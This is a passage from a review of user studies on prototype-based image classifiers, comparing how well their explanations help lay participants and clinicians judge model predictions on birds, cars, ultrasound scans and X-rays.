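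InfoDisent did better, and its difference on birds is slightly larger than ProtoPNet's. Struski and colleagues conclude that its users are less overconfident than someone guessing at random. That holds for ImageNet but not for birds, where participants rejected only 42.7% of the wrong predictions, less than the half that random guessing would reject. On ImageNet, InfoDisent's patches helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones about as well as Grad-CAM's heat maps did.

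These comparisons are rough because they come from separate studies with different participants, photographs and models. The InfoDisent and EPIC papers took their ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM figures from HIVE instead of repeating the tests. Borycki and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question, which would remove people who accepted everything.

### Which of two classes did the model choose?

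Ma and colleagues introduced the two-class task in 2023 to compare ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches per prototype, with ProtoPNet, which shows one. They adapted it from HIVE's four-way task. Later studies used similar versions, again on birds:

| Method | Correct choices | Participants | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | about 50 | Ma and colleagues |
| EPIC | 55% | 60 | Borycki and colleagues |
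| PIP-Net | 60.0% | 30 | LucidPPN study |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% | about 50 | Ma and colleagues |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% | 60 | Struski and colleagues |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | 30 | LucidPPN study |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, and ProtoPNet's result is not distinguishable from that. All the other methods beat chance, but EPIC's 55% is only one more correct answer in 20 than guessing would give. On ImageNet, EPIC reached 56.8% and InfoDisent 59.3%.

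Only two pairs of methods were tested side by side, so the table is not a reliable ranking. Ma and colleagues found a clear advantage for ProtoConcepts over ProtoPNet (p = 0.003), which supports their argument that a single patch is often ambiguous. *LucidPPN* (2024) reports an advantage over PIP-Net for its own design, which separates colour from shape and texture, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.044, one-sided test).

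The LucidPPN study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Because the model's choice was always the right species, a participant could succeed by picking the patches that looked most like the bird in the photograph. The score would then partly measure how well people match birds by eye. It also can't show whether participants would notice when the model is wrong.

Two studies from 2026 used other questions. *DisParQ* had 120 people judge whether a prototype's patches showed the same part and predict the model's reasoning from its explanations. On cars, its prototypes scored significantly better than those of one of the two rival methods. On the more varied PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods similarly low for consistency. For ProDG, which illustrates channels with generated pictures, Borycki and colleagues asked people which of two explanations matched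 the photograph better, one that started from the most strongly activated class names or one that started from random classes. This is more a test of whether the pictures resemble the photograph than of whether people understand the decision.

### Letting users split a confusing prototype

The studies so far treat the explanation as fixed. YoursProtoP, the 2025 method from *Personalized Interpretability* for splitting mixed prototypes, lets users correct a PIP-Net themselves. It works as follows:

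1. The user looks at a prototype's patches and decides whether they are inconsistent.
2. If so, the user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else.
3. The program copies the prototype's channel, along with its weights to the classes.
4. Training adjusts the two copies so that one responds to A and the other to B, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
5. A short final training step refits the class weights of the two channels.

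Fifty-four people tried this, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw the ten prototypes that an automatic search had rated most inconsistent.

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that users found inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes that users rated more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
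| Average time | 6 min 9 s | 9 min 45 s | 7 min 58 s |
| Average number of decisions | 120 | 113 | 95 |

Going through ten prototypes takes little effort, but the original PIP-Net for birds uses 495, which would take a user about five hours at the same pace. The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that some of those prototypes mix more than two concepts, which the method can't separate in a single split.

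When the program split prototypes automatically, without the participants' labels, accuracy on birds stayed at 84.3% and a larger share of patches showed the same body part. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so correcting hundreds of prototypes might also lower accuracy on real photographs.

Participants had done the splitting themselves before they rated the new prototypes, which may have made their ratings more generous. The study also didn't test whether the new prototypes helped them judge predictions better. A clearer prototype might help someone notice a mistake, but it might also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

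### Clinicians with a prototype network

Online participants know little about birds and lose nothing by trusting a wrong answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who had to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so they had no training in estimating age by eye.

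The network predicts which of 13 age ranges a pregnancy falls into, from week 13 to week 42. Its prototypes can count towards several ranges, because neighbouring ages look alike. Nicolson and colleagues also removed small weights, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the network's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before. This makes the short explanation more complete than ProtoPNet's usual display.

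Each clinician assessed 65 images at each of three stages, with at least a day between stages.

| Stage | Average error | Standard deviation across clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 4.3 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days | 6.6 |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 4.2 |

The predictions helped the clinicians considerably. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant and could be due to practice, because the explanations always came last. The study included only ten clinicians, so it also can't rule out a moderate benefit. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting every prediction.

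Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which comes closest to HIVE's judging task. Clinicians relied on the network appropriately if they moved towards its estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, and did not when it was less accurate. They did so in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates, but their trust in the network did not increase.

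Some of the clinicians' comments describe problems that automatic tests had already found. One clinician wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and that a box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front. Another could not understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages. When the clinicians rated the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice, their average fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards.

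### When an explanation supports a wrong diagnosis

*Proto-Caps* reports a study that, unlike HIVE, compares explanations with the model's prediction alone. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules on scans with only the prediction, with scores for the nodule's attributes added, or with both scores and prototypes of those attributes. The explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. A habit of agreeing with the computer can't fully explain this, because the radiologists also saw the prediction when they had no explanation. The group was small, however, and the prototypes illustrate named attributes, unlike ProtoPNet's unlabelled patches.

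*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, found that explanations helped when they were about as correct as the model's advice and did harm when they weren't, for example when correct advice came with an inaccurate explanation. By this account, a prototype network's explanations should look worse when its prediction is wrong, but ProtoPNet's training has no term that rewards this.

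Experts may also find examples less persuasive than marks on the image. In a 2024 study, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some of the explanations were similar images from earlier cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) reports that the physicians trusted local explanations, which point to the relevant area of the X-ray, more, whether or not the advice was correct. Lower trust in examples could protect physicians from wrong advice but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

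Explanations do sometimes help in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In one of them, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance or confirmation bias, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

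Similar cases can help experts more directly as reference material than as explanations of a model's answer. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes a system that finds whole microscope slides similar to a new one. Four readers graded liver cancers first without the system and then with the five most similar slides, and their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. On a second task, with a different set of slides, the gains were smaller and one reader became slightly less accurate. All four reported more confidence on both tasks.
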